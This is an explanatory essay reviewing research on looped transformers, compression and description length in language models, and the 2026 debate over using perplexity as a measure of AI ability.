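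To simulate a machine that uses *s* cells of tape for *t* steps, a transformer then needs a context window proportional to *s* and a chain of thought proportional to *s* × *t*. With 1,000 cells and a million steps, the chain is about a billion symbols long, ignoring constants. Li and Wang prove that the problems a fixed-size transformer can solve with a given window are exactly those that a Turing machine can solve with a proportional amount of memory.

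If the machine is universal, its prompt can contain the program, so by Sutskever's simulation argument no other design allows much shorter programs. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt, but notes that a transformer does not necessarily learn to work this way.

### Separating extra steps from shared weights

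A looped transformer may do well because it takes extra steps or because all its steps share the same weights. Saunshi and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing each looped model with two ordinary ones. One runs the same layers only once, so it has the same number of weights but takes fewer steps. The other has a different layer for each of the looped model's steps, so it does the same amount of arithmetic but has more weights.

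The first experiments used small models trained on three synthetic tasks. In the first, the model adds 32 three-digit numbers. In the second, it starts from the last letter of a string, finds the previous occurrence of that letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this 32 times. In the third, it solves chains of arithmetic like those in school word problems.

| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Different layers |
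|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Following 32 links | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Word-problem arithmetic | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

Almost all of the improvement came from the extra steps rather than from giving each step its own weights. These tasks have short rules that apply repeatedly, so the argument for stronger models predicts this result.

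Ordinary text also contains many facts. Saunshi and colleagues therefore trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. The largest model had 24 different layers and about a billion weights. The tests included questions answered from memory, questions about a supplied passage, mathematical word problems, and simple puzzles such as finding *d* after reading *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a*, *d* = *b*.

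| Layers | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a passage | Word problems | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, run once | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12, run once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4, run once | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

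Looping always improved on running the same layers once, but 24 different layers still predicted text better and remembered more. The loss was about 0.09 bits per token higher with 12 layers run twice than with 24 different layers. On the puzzles, however, accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher with four layers run six times than with 24 different layers, and 37.5 points higher than with the same four layers run once.

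Some of the smaller differences may not be reliable. The model with 12 layers run twice scored 34.3% on word problems. A variant that repeated only the middle four of its 12 layers had the same number of weights and steps, but it scored 28.3%, slightly below the 24-layer model.

Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary models at points in training where they predicted text equally well. Both did about equally well on questions answered from memory, but the looped models did better on word problems, puzzles and questions about a passage. Like the matched comparisons by Petty and colleagues, this is evidence of a better inductive bias and not just a better fit to the training text.

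To isolate the effect of similar weights, the researchers also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The number of layers, weights and steps stayed the same. Perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on word problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on puzzles. Accuracy on questions answered from memory also rose slightly.

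A network whose layers nearly repeat has a shorter description, so this result fits the idea that a preference for short programs helps. But Saunshi and colleagues did not measure description length, and a penalty one-tenth as strong lowered accuracy on the puzzles to 42.5%. They consider it an open question why looped models reason better.

### Combining facts that training kept apart

Kohli and colleagues tested whether looped transformers can combine facts that appeared only separately in training. They made up 40,000 facts linking 2,000 entities by 200 kinds of relation, and included each fact on its own in the training data. The training data also included 273,600 two-step questions, which used only 95% of the facts. The out-of-distribution test consisted of nearly 2,000 two-step questions that used only the other 5%.

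A four-layer transformer run once did not generalise in this way, however long it trained. Nor did a transformer with eight different layers. Running four layers twice did produce this generalisation with the same number of steps as the eight-layer network, so the extra steps weren't enough without shared weights. The model learned the task in about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops, and about 2,000 with four.

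The models first memorised the training questions, then answered new questions built from the familiar 95% of facts, and only much later answered questions built from the held-out facts. This resembles grokking, with an extra stage for out-of-distribution questions.

Kohli and colleagues examined the networks' internal numbers to find out why the eight-layer network failed. It could find the intermediate entity in a held-out question, but only in its last layers, which left too few to look up the next fact. Training had not required it to store those facts in the layers where the second step takes place. A looped transformer reuses the same layers, so a fact available in one loop is also available in the next.

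### Longer chains and more loops at test time

A trained looped transformer can run for more loops than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues tested whether this helps with longer chains of facts. They first trained models on two-step questions, then added longer ones each time a model reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. They stopped training when the model could no longer reach that accuracy.

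A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 facts, and extra loops at test time let it handle chains of up to 17. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 and handled up to 24 with extra loops. None of the models generalised to longer chains without extra loops, and the extra loops helped only models trained with more than four loops. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers didn't generalise beyond the lengths they had learned.

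The models with more loops had also trained on longer chains, so the researchers repeated the comparison with training chains of at most 12 facts. Training with six loops then let a model generalise to chains of 14 facts, and training with eight loops let it generalise to 19. A model whose number of loops varied randomly between two and eight during training also reached 19.

Adding loops at first strengthened the model's preference for the right answer over the closest alternative, but eventually weakened it, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The preference started out weaker on longer chains, so there was less of it to lose. Training with a varying number of loops slowed the decline, but the resulting model stopped improving on long chains after about 15 loops.

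The results also depended on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero, so that each loop left its input unchanged at the start of training. With ordinary random initial weights, five runs of the same five-loop model behaved differently. One was stable but gained nothing from extra loops, another was stable and did gain, and the other three gained to varying degrees but then got worse.

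In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts appeared to handle 80 because they were guessing the answer from the last few relations. If several entities can lead to the same one, a long chain may end in the same place almost wherever it starts. The researchers removed this shortcut by making each relation pair every entity with a different one, so the answer always depended on the whole chain.

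### Why repeated layers might help

One explanation is that sharing weights pushes the network to learn a single rule that it can apply repeatedly. Kohli and colleagues' experiments support this. The model whose number of loops varied needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but very few more steps to learn chains of up to 19. After it had learned chains of 20, as few as 50 more training steps on chains of 21 brought its accuracy on them above 90%.

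Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, tested this explanation on one of the models that Kohli and colleagues had released. While the model worked through a chain of ten facts, they replaced the part of its internal state that represented the current entity with the corresponding part from another chain with the same remaining relations. When they did this between the second and fifth of six loops, the final answer changed to the one that the new entity implied in 79% to 97% of cases. Random changes of the same size had this effect far less often. When the other chain had reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same more than 99.5% of the time.

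So the network represents the current entity in a form that later loops can use regardless of how the network reached it, much as a program stores a value in a variable. Within one loop, a replacement usually changed the next two entities in the chain and sometimes the third, so the network doesn't simply look up one fact per loop. The evidence from these replacements is limited to one model trained on a synthetic task.

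Another explanation is that looping makes good solutions easier for gradient descent to reach. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) picture the training error as the height of a landscape in which a river runs gently downhill between valley walls. They conjecture that training an ordinary transformer gets stuck on a broad, flat valley floor. In a looped transformer, the valley is narrower and its walls vary in steepness, so training bounces between them and moves further downriver.

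In the main illustration, a single attention layer had to predict the fourth symbol of a sequence from the first three. The layer quickly learned the common sequences when it was run once, but then stopped improving on the rare ones. When it was run three times, it kept improving on the rare ones, from 44.65% to 54.72%. The measured curvature of the training error in different directions also kept changing for much longer in the looped model, as the conjecture predicts.

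This comparison cannot show that the landscape was responsible, because the looped model also carried out three times as many steps. A network with three different layers would have been a better control. The accuracies were also measured on the training data, so they show that looping improved the fit, not that it improved generalisation at equal fit. The landscape explanation does not easily explain the results of Kohli and colleagues' eight-layer network, which learned its training questions and generalised to new ones of the same kind, but failed on the held-out facts.

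### When extra loops stop helping

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, offers a third explanation based on fixed points, which are internal states that another loop leaves unchanged. If nearby states move towards a fixed point, small errors die out and the model can run for any number of loops without getting worse. For this to be useful, the fixed point must also depend on the input.

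Suppose each loop halves a number. Whether it starts at 6 or 10, the number approaches 0, so the input is eventually lost. If each loop halves the number and then adds the original input, the number settles at 12 for an input of 6 and at 20 for an input of 10.

Labovich proves that looped networks in general have a similar problem. If a network sees the input only at the start, then for almost every setting of its weights, its fixed points are isolated. The input can affect which fixed point the network reaches, but not where that point is. The effect of a small change in the input also shrinks exponentially as the state settles, which gives gradient descent little signal. Feeding the input back in at every loop allows it to shift the fixed points. Rescaling the state after each loop as well makes it easier to find weights that give stable fixed points.

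Labovich tested small looped transformers on chess problems, sudoku and prefix sums, which are running totals along a string of bits. The prefix-sum models were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Every configuration that did not receive the input at every loop had 0% accuracy on the long strings, while the best models that did receive it solved the task. Among models that received the input at every loop, rescaling the state raised the best score on hard problems by 13 percentage points in sudoku and 4.5 in chess.

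Stable fixed points therefore explain how a model can avoid overthinking, but they don't guarantee that it has learned the right procedure. Labovich describes them as necessary but not sufficient, since some models that met the conditions still did poorly. Kohli and colleagues' models also generalised to somewhat longer chains without seeing the input at every loop. When the researchers fed the input back in, overthinking remained.

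### What looping cannot store

Looping does not let a network store more facts. Massoli and colleagues trained transformers on made-up biographies that included details such as each person's birth city and employer. Models with the same number of weights memorised the same number of bits whether they ran their layers once, four times or eight times. This confirmed a result from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which attributes its looped models' advantage to better use of knowledge rather than greater storage.

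The theory of description length predicts this limit, because the details were random and so cannot be described much more briefly. The five details that Massoli and colleagues measured take about 47 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that transformers store about two bits per weight, so storing these details for 100,000 people would take about 2.3 million weights, with or without loops.

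The loops did affect when the facts became readable from the model's internal state. With 20,000 people, a four-loop model reached 95% of its final score after about two loops, and with 100,000 people it took nearly all four. But an eight-loop model took almost twice as many loops to retrieve the same facts, so the delay did not show how many steps retrieval needed. When the researchers trained models to give the answer after every loop, almost all the information was readable after the first. A network may therefore spread a computation over the available steps without needing them. Csordás and colleagues interpreted the layers of larger ordinary models the same way.

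### Comparisons at equal cost

Running a model's layers *N* times in training takes about *N* times as much arithmetic. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that using this arithmetic to train *N* times as many weights usually works better. They argue that researchers should therefore compare looped models with larger ordinary ones.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, which apply their layers four times, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. The looped models need far fewer weights, but four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10.4 billion, so they reduce computation much less, or not at all.

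Gao and colleagues tried to make looped models outperform ordinary ones with the same amount of computation. Their ordinary model had 30 billion weights and used about 3 billion for each token. The looped model had 20 billion, used about 2 billion for each token, and ran each layer twice. After training on about 600 billion tokens, the looped model overtook the ordinary one on the average of eight tests, and it stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Looped models also did better in four smaller comparisons.

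However, the researchers matched the time per training step, not the amount of arithmetic. The looped model stored fewer layers, which freed memory and let the hardware work more efficiently. They used the saved time to make the model wider and slightly deeper, so by their estimate it did about 42% more arithmetic per token. The result shows that looping can be worthwhile on real hardware, but not that it makes better use of each arithmetic operation.

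In a separate test, Gao and colleagues compared running the same layers more times with storing more layers. Most of the benefit of repeating layers came from the second run, and each further run added less than the one before. The model with twice as many stored layers used substantially more computation than the one that repeated its layers, so the comparison was not equal.

The order of the repeats also matters. Kohli and colleagues' looped models repeat the whole stack, so a later step can use facts stored in the first layer. Gao and colleagues ran each layer twice before moving on to the next, and found that this eventually gave better results than repeating the whole stack. But their model cannot return to facts stored in the first layer once it has moved past it, so its advantage is unlikely to come from the mechanism that let Kohli and colleagues' models combine held-out facts.

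## Whether larger language models compress better once their own size is counted

Sutskever suggested that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor, which replaces data with the shortest program that outputs it. Testing this on a language model requires adding the bits that describe the model to the bits it needs to encode the text.

### From loss to file size

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress a text into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first symbol a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that occurs, divides that share among the possible second symbols, and repeats this until the text ends. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) uses the text AIXI as an example. The model gives A a probability of 45%, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, it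 gives I a probability of 60%, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After the last symbol, the encoder writes down a binary fraction that identifies the remaining interval, which takes seven bits here. The decoder runs the same model, so it can compute the same shares and recover each symbol.

The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, and identifying an interval of width *w* takes at most about log₂(1/*w*) + 2 bits. The two extra bits are needed only once per file, so they hardly matter for a long text. Training loss usually uses natural logarithms, so dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. A loss of 2 per token is about 2.9 bits, so a billion tokens would take about 361 megabytes.

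### Two ways to count the model

The receiver needs the model too, so the sender can either store the trained weights in the file or send only the training program, including the seed for its random numbers. In the second method, which researchers call prequential coding, sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender uses it to encode some text, the receiver decodes that text, and both train their copies on it before moving on to the next piece. The file contains the training program and the encoded text, and the length of each encoded piece depends on how well the network predicted it before training on it.

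Suppose two language models are trained on a text of 100 million tokens, which takes 1,600 million bits uncompressed. The smaller model averages 4.2 bits per token during training and reaches 4.0 by the end. The larger one averages 3.9 and reaches 3.5.

| Millions of bits | 10 million weights | 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 160 | 1,600 |
| Text, using the trained model | 400 | 350 |
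| Total with stored weights | 560 | 1,950 |
| Total with prequential coding | 420 | 390 |

If the file stores the weights, the smaller model produces the smaller file, and the larger model's file is bigger than the uncompressed text. Storing the larger model would save space only for a text of more than about 2.9 billion tokens. With prequential coding, the larger model has the smaller total. The training program might add 0.1 million bits to either model's total.

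Both totals are lengths of real programs that output the text, so both are upper bounds on its Kolmogorov complexity, and the smaller one is more informative. The prequential total also lets us estimate how much information training added to the weights. For the larger model this is 390 − 350 = 40 million bits, or 0.4 bits per weight, whereas the file with stored weights uses 16 bits per weight.

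Prequential coding tests generalisation directly, because the network predicts each piece of text before training on it. Networks that learn quickly compress the text more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, which suggests that they often compress better under this method. But the receiver has to repeat the whole training run to decode the file, so few researchers use the method with large models.

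### Compressing text, images and speech

Delétang and colleagues stored the models' weights along with the compressed data. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and split the data into separate 2,048-byte pieces for the language models. The Chinchilla models were trained mainly on text. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound, while gzip and LZMA2 work on any file. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original.

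| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 |
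| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The abstract gives slightly better figures for the largest model, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. Either way, a model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have adapted to the patterns in each piece while processing it. The 3.2-million-weight transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the image and speech files. The text results are less informative about generalisation, because the small transformer had trained on the first tenth of the test text and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

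Counting the weights reverses the ranking of the Chinchilla models. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 140 gigabytes, while the text it compresses takes up only one. But the ranking depends on how much text is compressed. If the compression rates in the table held for longer texts, the 7-billion-weight model would overtake the 1-billion one at about 1.1 terabytes, and the 70-billion one would take the lead at about 6.6 terabytes. That amount is plausible, since the largest Chinchilla model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is several terabytes of text.

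Delétang and colleagues measured this trade-off using small transformers and at most a gigabyte of text. Each amount of text had a best model size, which grew with the amount of text.

The best model size also depends on how compactly one stores the weights. Ordinary file compressors shrank one transformer's weights by only about a tenth, but rounding them more coarsely could save much more. At four bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla would start to compress better than the 7-billion-weight version at about 1.7 terabytes of data instead of 6.6, provided that the rounding did not affect its predictions.

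### Larger models and simpler sequences

If each weight adds a fixed amount to a network's measured complexity, every large network looks complicated, even one that computes something simple. Goldblum and colleagues, who argued that real problems share structure that neural networks favour, examined language models' predictions instead. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position *i* using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it.

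The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, similar to the weighting in Solomonoff induction. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did and became confident after fewer terms.

This fits the idea that larger models come closer to the ideal, but it has another explanation. Number sequences that people write down often follow simple rules, so a model that has learned more from human text should give such sequences higher probability. To test for a preference before training, Goldblum and colleagues generated ten-symbol binary sequences with randomly initialised GPT-2 models. They measured complexity by the length of the repeating unit, so 0, 0, 0… has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1… has complexity 2. Simpler sequences were again exponentially more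 likely, and training strengthened the preference. This experiment mainly compared trained and untrained models, so it does not show whether size strengthens the initial preference. The formulas in the GPT-3 experiment had no loops, so neither experiment tests a preference for short programs that run for many steps.

Goldblum and colleagues also use code lengths to show what memorising random labels requires. If a classifier takes *K* bits to describe and *n* is the number of examples, then the shortest description of the labels, given the inputs, satisfies

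bits per label ≤ classifier's average loss in bits + (*K* + 2 log₂ *K* + constant) / *n*.

The term 2 log₂ *K* counts the bits needed to mark where the classifier's description ends. Random labels in ten categories take about 3.3 bits each, and almost no set of them can be compressed. A network that memorises random labels for 50,000 photographs must therefore contain at least about 166,000 bits. Zhang and colleagues' classifier had 1.6 million weights, more than enough to store this much information. A network that fits the real labels equally well may need far fewer bits.

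Goldblum and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to whether a learner should be small when data are scarce. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image classifier, did better than a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worse on ImageNet. They averaged the two networks' outputs, with a penalty on the transformer's share of the average, and the combination did well on all three datasets. Delétang and colleagues count all of a large model's parameters whatever the data, whereas here the larger network adds to the penalty only when the combination relies on it.

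### Guarantees for language models

Wilson's theorem measures error as the fraction of predictions that are wrong, which cannot exceed one, but a language model's loss has no upper limit. If the model gives the next token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that token alone adds 332 bits to the loss.

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues got round this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by mixing the model's prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. Suppose that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and that guessing makes up a tenth of the mixture. No token then costs more than 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to any token. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

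test loss ≤ training loss + Δ√[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*].

Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss, about 18.8 bits in the example. *K* is the length of the compressed model, and *n* is the number of documents rather than tokens, because tokens in the same document are not independent.

With ten million documents, the allowance for a model with 100 million weights of 16 bits each is about 140 bits per token. That is useless, since guessing uniformly takes only 15.6 bits. To bring the allowance down to 4 bits, the whole model would have to fit into about 1.3 million bits. Lotfi and colleagues achieved this sort of compression by restricting how training could change the weights, so that a short list of numbers determined all the changes. They obtained meaningful guarantees for models with nearly a billion weights, and larger models had better guarantees.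 So with good enough compression, a model with more weights can have a shorter description for the same quality of prediction.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use a martingale inequality, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it. An older inequality of the same type, due to David Freedman, shows how the terms fit together. If *v* limits the variance of the loss, *b* limits how far one token's loss can fall below its expected value, and *C* is (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) divided by the number of tokens, then the test loss of a compressed model exceeds its training loss by at most about

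√(2*vC*) + 2*bC*/3.

Compressing the model by rounding its weights also raises the training loss a little, and this quantization error has to be added.

The language models that perform best for a given amount of computation all have roughly the same number of training tokens per weight, often put at about 20. If each weight takes two bits, *C* is about 0.07 whatever the model's size. Suppose *b* is 18.8 bits and the loss typically varies by 2 bits from token to token. The two terms are then 0.74 and 0.87 bits. If the loss varies by only 1 bit, the first term falls to 0.37 bits and the second stays the same.

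Finzi and colleagues improve on this by measuring the variance from the data instead of assuming a limit. They find that the variance and the quantization error fall as models grow, so the guarantee gets tighter with scale. They argue that larger models tolerate coarser rounding because the rate at which a model takes in new information grows more slowly than its capacity. The imaginary models above follow this pattern, with 2 bits of learned information per weight in the smaller one and 0.4 in the larger.

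These results are good evidence that large language models do not have to overfit just because they have so many weights. But the training data grow in proportion to the model, so the theorem does not cover enlarging a model while keeping the data fixed, which would raise *C*. A tighter guarantee also does not necessarily mean that the actual difference between training and test loss has shrunk, and that difference is small anyway when the model is trained in a single pass through the data.

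### Training towards the ideal

A more direct approach is to train a network on the sort of data that Solomonoff induction assumes. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs for a universal machine, ran them, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time.

If coin tosses choose the bits of each program, a particular program of *l* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, which is its weight in Solomonoff induction. A network minimises its average loss by matching how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 1,000 of every 1,001 training sequences that begin with ten zeros continue with another zero. The best prediction is then another zero with probability 1,000/1,001, which is what the weighted average of programs would give. In practice, programs that run for too long have to be stopped, so the network can at best learn a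 time-limited version of Solomonoff induction.

Larger networks predicted these sequences better, and training on the sequences also helped with other kinds of patterns. These results are closer to Sutskever's suggestion than those on ordinary text, and they meet Sterkenburg's demand to name the universal machine. But as in the pixel experiment, the larger networks also had more weights, so the improvement may not come from extra computation.

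In 2025, Shaw and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. They proved that for transformers there are description-length penalties whose minimum compresses any dataset as well as the shortest program does, up to a constant, as the limits on the transformer's size and running time increase. The proof relies on transformers being able to simulate a universal computer. They also designed a penalty usable with gradient descent, under which weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few values. On an algorithmic task, this penalty favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training from random weights did not find it. The attempt to train recurrent networks from scratch with an MDL penalty had failed in a similar way.

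### Whether better compression brings wider ability

Sutskever's argument also requires that compressing text better should help with other tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that the average scores of about thirty public models on standard tests rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed outside text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers of different sizes did about equally well on other tasks once they had reached the same pretraining loss. This suggests size helps mainly by lowering the loss. However, Du and colleagues kept the architecture the same, and Saunshi and colleagues' looped models reasoned better than ordinary ones with equal loss.

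A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, it must get some other sequence wrong despite a very low perplexity. It also shows that the model with the lower perplexity can be the less accurate one. For example, a model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 90% confident has a loss of 0.47 bits per question. A model that answers 95% correctly but is always 99.9% confident has a higher loss, 0.50 bits, because each mistake adds about ten bits to its total.

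In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that perplexity be used to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that AI's various methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on very large amounts of data. OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had excluded from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use the same unit of text, that model would need 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 to encode the same code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity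 fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Loss per token is hard to compare between models with different tokenisers. If a new tokeniser splits a file into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even though the compressed file is the same size. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o and that the graph may not correct for this. thezvi also points out that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became much more capable.

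Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports figures published by Anthropic. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a log-perplexity between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5, a larger model, compressed better, with a log-perplexity of 0.876, but scored 137, lower than o1 and o3.

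Enlarging the model improved compression in this case, but the models OpenAI trained to write long chains of thought gained more ability. OpenAI says that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, so this measure does not capture the extra steps of computation these models perform before answering.
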